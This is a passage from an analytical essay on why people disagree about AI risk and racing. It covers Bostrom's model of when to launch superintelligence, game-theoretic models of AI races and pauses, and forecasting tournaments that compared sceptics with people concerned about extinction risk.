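But the table also supports the factual view. If AI halves the death rate, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, the risk accepted in the two cautious columns rises from 4.9% and 1.9% to 29.0% and 26.5%. Extra money means little to people who are already rich, but extra years of life directly offset the risk of losing years. So for two cautious people, the difference in their attitudes to risk matters far less than whether AI will cure the diseases of old age, which a forecaster could help answer.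 The person with a γ of about 1 would still accept roughly twice as much risk as either of them.

### When should superintelligence arrive?

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher best known for his 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what launch date would be best for people who are alive now. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that success would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

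(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

In practice leaders can also wait while researchers make the technology safer, though people will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the best number of years to wait is

(1/*r*) × ln[ *p* × (*m* + *d* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*) ]

Here *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The death rate is *m* before the launch (1/40) and *n* after a successful one (1/1,400). The discount rate *d* expresses how much less a person cares about a year of life the further off it is. If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the best time to launch is now. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year (so *r* is about 0.105), and *d* is 0. The bracket comes to 2.68, its logarithm is 0.99, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4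 years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* repeats the calculation for people with different preferences. All of the waits below assume a risk of 50% today.

| How the person values life | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life after success is twice as good | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years |
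| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, and extra years worth less in a long life | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 8.4 years |

Discounting favours delay here because most of the extra years are centuries away, while the danger is immediate. If the risk never fell below 50%, a person who counted every year equally would launch at once, while a person with a 3% discount rate would never launch. But if life after success would be much better, discounting favours launching sooner. Whether it would be better is partly a factual question, so only some of the differences in the table are purely about values.

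Age also matters. By the formula, with no discounting and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, a person with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and a person with 60 years left almost 13 years. They may have the same moral views and attitude to risk, and both can trust the forecast completely. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Older people may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, and younger people may prefer to hurry for their grandparents' sake, but he thinks these concerns roughly cancel.

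A government that gives priority to the worst-off would therefore launch sooner. One that thinks 70 years is a full life, and that further years add little, would wait much longer. Bostrom rejects the second view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their relatives and other representatives had underestimated how much the patients wanted to live, which is a factual mistake about the patients' values.

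Bostrom summarises his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, when they can study the real system and improve its safety fastest. He says his models don't justify any particular policy by themselves. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people as his all-things-considered view.

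### People who do not exist yet

Counting future generations can reverse the conclusion. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. On this view, a delay of up to ten million years would be worthwhile for that reduction in risk. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they rest on different views about whose lives count.

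Critics in the online discussion said that existing people do care about humanity's future, and that policies on climate change and nuclear waste cover decades or centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens. Both claims may be true, since a voter can care about the future but give it much less weight than the present. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's broadly accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. But he also writes that he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Under Bostrom's reasoning, someone that age has more reason to hurry than a young person, so at least part of their disagreement is probably about the size of the risk.

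Greater concern for the future can make people more or less cautious. When Jones greatly reduces the discount on future welfare, the highest acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, with a γ of 2, falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. Jones gets this result by treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept much less risk than his model allows.

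People also disagree about what would count as losing the future. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might be empty of everything we care about, with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. Both sides want to avoid an obvious catastrophe. But if both accepted a forecast that AI systems would peacefully take over from humans by 2100, they would still disagree about whether that was good.

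### Who gains, who is harmed and who decides

In Jones's simpler model, rich and poor people can disagree even if they have the same γ. Suppose γ is 2 and the AI carries a 2% risk of extinction each year. A person with average American consumption would never switch it on. A person with half that consumption, who values a year of life at only 2.5 times what they spend in a year, would run it for about five years and accept roughly a 10% chance of extinction to escape relative poverty.

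This assumes that the poorer person will share in the growth. One critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that powerful people might make AI obey only them and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which would be worse than death or ordinary life. Bostrom's models don't include this outcome. He notes that the country that leads in AI, and the people who take part in a successful launch, might gain more than others, but he sets such questions aside. An executive and a warehouse worker could therefore agree that AI has a 95% chance of making the world far richer and still disagree about whether to build it, because only the executive expects to own some of the wealth.

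Others object to how the decision is made, whatever its results. Another critic pointed out that a patient normally chooses whether to have surgery, while in Bostrom's analogy a planner chooses for everyone. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) describes a similar objection to genetically modified food. In many European countries, most people surveyed said they wouldn't buy it even if they knew it was safe, good for the environment and cheaper. They disliked the secrecy of the decisions, distrusted the motives of multinational companies, and worried about what would happen to farming and the landscape. A perfect forecast of the health risks would not have addressed these objections. Similarly, someone who thinks no private company has the right to impose a 1% risk of death on the public won't be satisfied to learn that the risk is 0.5%.

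### How more evidence can make a dispute worse

Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, goes further, arguing that research often deepens political disputes, even if every scientist is honest. A complicated subject yields far more facts than anyone can combine into one picture. People have to choose among them, and they can find sound evidence for opposite policies. He calls this an "excess of objectivity".

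Scientists' training can influence which facts they select. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. A geneticist who engineered crops found serious faults in their laboratory methods and called the paper worthless. An ecologist who studied how genes spread between plants acknowledged the faults but thought much of the paper was well supported and important. Sarewitz suggests that crop designers tend to notice the benefits they intend, while ecologists tend to notice unintended effects. Medical researchers and security specialists might differ similarly about AI.

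Further research can also reveal that people knew less than they thought. For over a decade, scientists estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year flowed through the rock at Yucca Mountain, the proposed American site for nuclear waste. Under pressure from critics, the government dug a tunnel and took samples. The water contained traces of Cold War bomb tests, so it must have travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. A group of outside experts then estimated the flow at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Although the uncertainty had grown, the government took the next step towards building the site in 2002. Sarewitz puts this down to the Republican party's control of national politics and its sympathy with the nuclear industry.

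This is good evidence that research may not produce agreement, but weaker evidence that research makes decisions worse. The earlier agreement at Yucca Mountain was probably mistaken, and it is better to learn that a nuclear waste site may be wet before filling it. Sarewitz also chose his examples to illustrate his argument. He accepts that the treaty to protect the ozone layer is the most obvious counterexample, though he thinks it succeeded partly because one group of chemicals was to blame and industry had found substitutes.

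Sarewitz would rather settle the conflict of values first. The Florida dispute in the 2000 American presidential election was over the simple question of who had more votes, but an unofficial newspaper recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for judging ballots. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the courts' authority. For deadlocked environmental disputes, he proposes a "quiet period" in which anyone who makes a scientific claim must also declare the values and interests behind it.

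Forecasting answers part of his argument. A forecaster has to weigh all the evidence and reduce it to one probability, which makes it harder for either side to quote only the evidence that suits it. But somebody still chooses the questions, and each side could quote only the accurate forecasts that suit it. One side might quote a forecast that AI will cure several cancers by 2035, and the other a forecast that it will help terrorists carry out an attack.

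### Disputes that information can settle

In *Values*, a chapter of his book on scientific advice, Pielke (2007) contrasts "tornado politics" with "abortion politics". In the first, 50 people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is approaching. They all want to live, so they need to know where it is, how strong it is and when it will arrive. In the second, the same people have to decide whether to allow abortion in their community, and new information is unlikely to lead them to agree. Pielke concludes that the role of science in a decision depends on how far people share values and how uncertain the facts are.

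People easily agree to shelter from a tornado because going down to the basement is little trouble compared with dying. Everyone would go even if the probability of being hit were low, and it is much higher once the tornado is in sight. If there were a 2% chance of a tornado next week, and the only safe course was to leave town for a month, people who all wanted to live might still disagree about whether to go. Some AI disputes resemble the tornado in sight, such as whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The dispute over whether AI should eventually replace humanity is more like the one over abortion. The dispute over a long pause resembles the month-long evacuation, because nearly everyone wants to survive but they disagree about how much to give up for a little more safety.

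A reviewer of Pielke's book replied in American Scientist (2008) that disputes can move from one kind to the other as people learn more. Many people once treated racial discrimination as a matter of values alone, and biology then undermined the belief that skin colour is linked to important differences in ability. New methods of reprogramming cells might likewise calm the dispute over embryonic stem cells by making embryos unnecessary. The reviewer also cites the 14-day limit on embryo research that a British commission proposed in 1984. People with different values could accept this rule even though the commission hadn't proved that an embryo's moral status changes on the fourteenth day.

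These replies make it risky to call a dispute purely moral before testing the beliefs behind it, but they don't show that better information usually changes values. Racism persisted after biology discredited it, and someone who opposes stem cell research because it destroys embryos can accept a method that doesn't without changing their values.

### Can people with different values trade?

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, doubt that people will come to share the right values. If there is one correct morality, it may be so alien that people who discover it don't want to follow it. If there isn't, people who start with different values are unlikely to arrive at the same very specific ones. Their summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), sets a high standard for convergence, which must be widespread, accurate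 and motivating.

*Convergence and Compromise* asks whether humanity will reach a nearly ideal future, which it says requires hitting a narrow target. People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. The paper observes that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed to build them. Leaders deciding on a pause need far less agreement, because their thresholds only have to be on the same side of the forecast. Doubts about moral convergence are therefore weaker evidence against agreement on a particular policy than against reaching a nearly ideal future.

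Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence combined with trade. Suppose Alma and Carl must decide how quickly to approve AI for use in medicine, and whether to pause work on AI that improves itself. Alma gives 8 points to a pause and 3 to slow medical approval, while Carl gives 8 to fast approval and 3 to avoiding a pause. With an even chance of getting everything they want, each can expect 5.5 points. If they agree on fast medical approval and a pause, both get 8 without changing their values. A forecaster could help by showing them how much the medical work can achieve during a pause.

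Trade is easier when people can divide things up. Two groups with different ideals could each have part of a much richer world, but Alma can't live in a part safe from extinction while Carl takes the risk in another. Money may not persuade her either. If she has a γ of 2 and expects no extension of life, then in Jones's model even infinite consumption can't compensate her for a risk above 7.1%. The offer of a much longer life might persuade her to accept a higher risk.

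Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that someone could extort concessions by threatening to create outcomes others find terrible, which could eliminate the gains from trade or leave everyone worse off. Even without threats, Alma has to trust Carl to stop work on self-improving AI once he has the medical approvals he wanted.

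## The view that strategic incentives drive the conflict

Alma's worry that Carl might break their bargain doesn't depend on her values or her estimate of the danger. People who stress strategic incentives think such worries drive most of the race to build advanced AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay that disputes their argument, sums it up as "if we don't build it, then they will". Leaders who reason this way could accept the same forecasts, want the same future and dislike risk equally, and still race.

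### Adding a rival to the threshold test

The threshold test set the value of waiting at 0, as if nothing would happen while a leader waited. Suppose instead that a rival will build the system anyway, and that the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is the same whoever builds it. A leader who proceeds wins the race, and gains *B* if all goes well. A leader who waits loses the race, which costs *R* if all goes well. A catastrophe costs the leader *L* in either case, because it harms everyone. The two choices are then worth

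proceeding: (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

waiting: −(1 − *p*) × *R* − *p* × *L*

The term *p* × *L* appears in both lines, so it cancels out when the leader compares them. Proceeding is better by

(1 − *p*) × (*B* + *R*)

which is positive for any *p* below 100%. Take a leader for whom *B* is 1, *L* is 9 and *R* is 0.5. Without a rival, this leader would stop at a risk of 10%. With a rival, even a forecast of 50% makes proceeding worth −4.00 and waiting worth −4.75. The leader expects a terrible result in both cases and still proceeds.

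*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds the same cancellation in a more elaborate model, in which two rivals choose when to deploy. Rational rivals sometimes deploy even though they expect to lose by it, under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region". This region grows with the severity of the catastrophe, which lowers the value of deploying but gives neither rival a reason to hold back alone. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause is consistent with this reasoning.

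However, *p* still matters if the rivals can pause together. Suppose both race and each has an even chance of winning. The race is then worth

(1 − *p*) × (*B* − *R*)/2 − *p* × *L*

to each of them, and a joint pause is worth 0. Both prefer the pause when the race is worth less than 0, which happens when

*p* > (*B* − *R*) / (2*L* + *B* − *R*).

With the same numbers as before, this is 0.5/18.5, or 2.7%. A leader who would accept a 10% risk to build the system alone should accept less than 3% to take part in a race, since the rival may win. If losing is as bad as winning is good, both leaders would rather pause, however small the risk.

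Leaders may want a joint pause and still not keep it. The next table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the leaders under three forecasts.

| | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This leader races, the rival pauses | +0.90 | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | +0.16 | −0.21 | −1.60 |
| This leader pauses, the rival races | −0.59 | −0.93 | −2.20 |

At 1%, both leaders prefer a race to a joint pause. At 5%, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. At 20%, they face a trust dilemma, in which neither wants to race if the other has paused, but each will race if they expect the other to. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at 10%, the leader's original threshold, because a leader whose rival has really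 stopped faces the original choice again.

A shared forecast can't persuade a leader to stop unilaterally, but it can show both leaders that a joint pause is worthwhile, and if the forecast probability of catastrophe is high enough, neither has an incentive to cheat. Values still matter. If a catastrophe is only four times as bad for Carl as success is good, he wants a joint pause only above 5.9%, so a forecast of 5% leaves him in favour of racing. If a forecast of what happens to the loser then convinced him that losing would be 0.8 times as bad as success is good, rather than 0.5 times, his threshold would fall to 2.4% and he would want the pause.

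### When the risk depends on who builds

The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to build. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States could build a superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers Chinese control as bad as a catastrophe. Building is then the smaller risk. But if a forecaster convinced American leaders that the chance of China building was only 5%, waiting would be safer. The example also depends on treating defeat as equal to extinction, which is a value judgement. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who took the opposite view. When scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than risk ending humanity.

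The rival's plans may also depend on what the leader does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A leader who races on the assumption that the rival will build anyway may therefore help make that assumption true.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same whoever builds. Suppose the rival would create a 20% risk and a careful leader only 10%. Waiting is still worth −2.20, but proceeding rises from −1.00 to 0, so a careful builder has an even stronger reason to go first. But each rival may think it is the careful one, and if both do, at least one must be wrong. A forecaster could help with this factual dispute by estimating the risk separately for each builder.

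Entering a race can also make everyone less careful. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% when the rival builds without pressure and 20% when the leader joins, waiting is worth −0.93 and proceeding −1.00, so the leader should wait. Someone who considers catastrophe 99 times as bad as success is good should wait even if joining raises the risk only from 5% to 6.5%. To choose, the leader needs two forecasts of catastrophe, one conditional on waiting and one on proceeding, rather than a single probability.

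*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that determine the risk by dividing their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race to achieve AGI (AI with general human-level ability) even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. The trap can therefore arise even when the risk isn't fixed.

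### Why rivals miss deals that would benefit both

Wars raise a similar puzzle, because both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing in advance to a deal that reflects the likely outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders fail to reach such a deal. He imagined two states dividing $100, each of which can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

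If both sides feel certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. The conflict then comes from a factual error. Military analysts may reach different conclusions from the same evidence because war is complicated, and a good forecaster could help them. But Fearon thought this could not explain wars between fully rational states. Such states would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and if their evidence differed, they would both gain by sharing it. So he looked for reasons they might not share it, or might fight even after they had.

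One reason is that states have private information and incentives to misrepresent it. They know more than their rivals about their own strength and willingness to fight, but they exaggerate to win concessions or hide their strength to keep an advantage. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had expected Russia to bluster and discounted the warnings. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and a better plan of attack, but it couldn't convince the Russians of this without revealing the plan, which would have made it less likely to work.

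Forecasters could probably only partly ease this problem. They have less reason than a rival government to bluff, and they can combine public evidence better than a busy minister. But most European observers in 1904 also expected Russia to win, so a forecaster using public evidence would probably have made the same mistake as the Tsar. Avoiding it would have required secret information that Japan had good reason to withhold.

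Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, the lack of trust that can also block a treaty. Suppose the two states will divide $100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes all of it. This year they are equally strong, so war is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = $480 to each. An even split for ten years is worth $500, so both prefer it. But both know that from next year one of them will be certain to win any war. The stronger state will then have no reason to keep sharing, so the weaker one can expect at most this year's $100 from peace. It attacks now because war is still worth $480 to it.

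Neither side has made a mistake in this example. The weaker state attacks because it correctly foresees the change in power, and it might have stayed at peace if it had wrongly expected the two to remain equal. Fearon notes that agreement about relative power partly causes such wars. In an AI race, a reliable forecast that one country will have superintelligence in two years might similarly lead its rival to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's main explanations to AI and describes commitment as the more dangerous problem.

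Better forecasts don't make a promise enforceable, but they could help when one party is reliable and the other doubts it, for example by giving an accurate probability that the first will comply. When each side would cheat, an accurate forecaster will predict that, so ways of checking compliance are more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that research on verification may be well suited to cooperation between rivals. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

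Fearon also considered whether states fight over stakes that nobody can divide, such as which of two princes should take the Spanish throne. He found this explanation less convincing, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues, and could even draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts to avoid wars. The benefits of winning an AI race may be divisible even if first place isn't. Tan suggests that competitors would have less reason to rush if the winner had to share enough of the prize. A forecast could show rivals how much there would be to share, as Drexler hopes, but it wouldn't make military supremacy divisible.

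### Saying what is convenient

Fearon's account also gives a reason to doubt what leaders say about AI. In his model, if a state can say anything without penalty, and its rival would demand less from a tougher opponent, weak and tough states will both claim to be tough, so the rival learns nothing from the claim. A statement is informative only if someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by making it.

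Companies and officials have similar incentives. An executive seeking investment has a reason to describe a product as both powerful and safe. An official seeking a larger budget has a reason to say that a foreign rival is close behind. Someone whose company is ahead might exaggerate the danger if strict rules would hurt smaller competitors more. Fearon's evidence comes from wars, so these are inferences from his theory and not findings about AI companies. These exaggerations differ from wishful thinking because the speaker may privately hold an accurate belief.

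In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies kept building more powerful systems. They may have believed the statement and raced anyway, as the cancellation argument predicts. But they gave up little by signing it, so it is weak evidence of what they believed. A company that delayed a profitable product or let inspectors into its data centres would give stronger evidence.

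If a leader claims the risk is low only because that is convenient, the leader has no mistaken belief for a better forecast to correct. The forecast might still help by making the claim embarrassing, which is also how Shulman expected public forecasts to restrain politicians. Researchers who compare only public statements may mistake a conflict of interest for a factual dispute.

### An experiment with a small race

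*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in a simple race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

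Unsafe choices raised the winner's risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had acted unsafely. In the 60% version, a winner who acted unsafely half the time faced a 30% risk.

| Maximum risk | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
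| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The comparison planned in advance, between 60% and 90%, showed no significant difference. Participants acted unsafely somewhat more often in the 10% version, which was added later, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict how often they acted unsafely.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. If the rival had acted unsafely in the previous round, the odds that a participant would do so roughly doubled. The effect of race position is less clear. After a round in which both players had acted safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant and lost significance when first-round choices were excluded. Among people who had just acted unsafely against a safe rival, a lead seemed, if anything, to encourage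 another unsafe choice. The evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness is therefore better than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned either analysis in advance, and they warn that neither establishes cause and effect.

The results don't show that people ignore risk, because the rules made a little unsafe play very profitable, even in the 90% version. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a single unsafe choice would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback. The experiment also doesn't test the cancellation argument, because the setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the loser too. A shared risk would give players even less reason to hold back. The results do suggest that, in a race, reassurance about a rival's conduct may change behaviour more than a higher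 estimate of the danger. But online volunteers playing for small bonuses face very different decisions from governments.

### Is racing itself a mistake?

Some critics accept that leaders are rational and self-interested, but deny that this leads to a race. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions they think advocates of an American race must make: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should be afraid of racing.

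If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building it. Strict secrecy would make an attack more likely, but weak secrecy would let China steal the technology and keep up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. A decisive advantage would require AI to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the United States kept control of the AI, a few people would hold enough power to overthrow American democracy.

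Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected value of 10*q* and racing has an expected value of 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation.

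They chose those numbers to make the point, and a pause requires more trust with other numbers. For the leader in the earlier table, at a forecast of 11%, a pause is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 87% likely to pause too. The required trust falls to 38% at a forecast of 20%, and to 9% at a forecast of 50%. Below 10%, no amount of trust is enough. Forecasters could therefore make an imperfect treaty acceptable by giving a credible warning, without changing anyone's values.

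Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could check such a treaty, because the data centres needed for superintelligence would be large and easy to distinguish from most civilian ones. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power. Fearon's work raises a different difficulty, because he thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if mutual trust were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the payoffs, leaders who keep racing have probably misjudged the dangers, and forecasts might correct them. But if leaders have judged the dangers correctly and would still gain by cheating, the race is a prisoner's dilemma after all.

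Tan disagrees with Abraham, Kavner and Moon partly about timing. In their 2025 model, two players choose whether to race at all, and stable cooperation is also possible if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival won't stop. On those assumptions, a warning that would have prevented the race might come too late to end it.

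*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) presents a model in which a moratorium can serve each country's own interest. Two countries choose once between racing and pausing. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, there is no such risk, but pausing makes a country less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1. For two evenly matched countries, the paper's formulas give these thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must be, on the same scale, before pausing is the better choice.

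| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the benefit, little technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if they rate the harm from a catastrophe below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. When one country is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the other races to overtake it.

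A country can rationally pause alone in this model because the risk depends on who wins. In the first row, a country that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and there is no catastrophe if it wins, so its pause lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. In the cancellation argument, waiting doesn't change the risk. A "pause" in the model is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, since one of the countries eventually builds superintelligence even if both pause. Leaders who think that a country that stops can't win, or that caution can't remove most of the danger, will find the result much less persuasive.

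Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited but improving, and they cite public warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people take the danger more seriously. They acknowledge that a race with more than two countries would probably make a pause harder to achieve. In their model, less uncertainty about the technology raises the thresholds, as the first two rows show. A convincing forecast that superintelligence is achievable could therefore make leaders keener to race, unless it also convinced them that losing control would be very damaging.

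## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk compared forecasts

Leaders have reasons to bluff, so their public disagreements are hard to interpret. Forecasters who win prizes for accuracy have fewer such reasons, so experiments with them are a better test of whether people who exchange evidence come to agree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months estimating the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to listen to each other as well as to persuade.

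*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" between the experts and the superforecasters. The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the hope behind this design was for the experts to supply knowledge, the superforecasters to supply judgement, and the two groups to converge on good predictions. They often agreed about the next few years of AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported that both groups had underestimated its progress.

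Critics had several explanations. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Others complained that discussion faded as the tournament went on, or that few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed a second experiment to meet these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together in April and May 2023 to find out what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for their estimates. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety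 researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for the project and recommended some of the concerned group.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse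 that kept the population under a million or the economy tiny for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After the debate, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The medians converged slightly, but little of this was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited how politicians and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six mentioned learning more about a relevant fact, namely how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a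 typing error.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The original report's subtitle was "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration", and for the journal they changed "potential and pitfalls" to "limits".

These 22 people were arguing about the probability of one defined event, so different views about how bad extinction would be cannot easily explain why they stayed so far apart. Commercial rivalry cannot easily explain it either, since they were not competing for a market or negotiating a treaty. Rosenberg and colleagues tested four other explanations: the groups might not have understood each other, or they might have had different expectations for events by 2030, different expectations for the longer run, or different outlooks on the world in general.

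### Did they understand each other?

The two sides mostly understood each other's arguments. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the ones the other side gave. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theories without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was technically difficult, and that competition would make companies careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement.

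In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a commenter pointed out that the concerned group's list began with the argument that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics left this argument out of their summary, and their own list began with the argument that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The two groups disagreed about which outcome to treat as normal and which would need an unlikely series of events.

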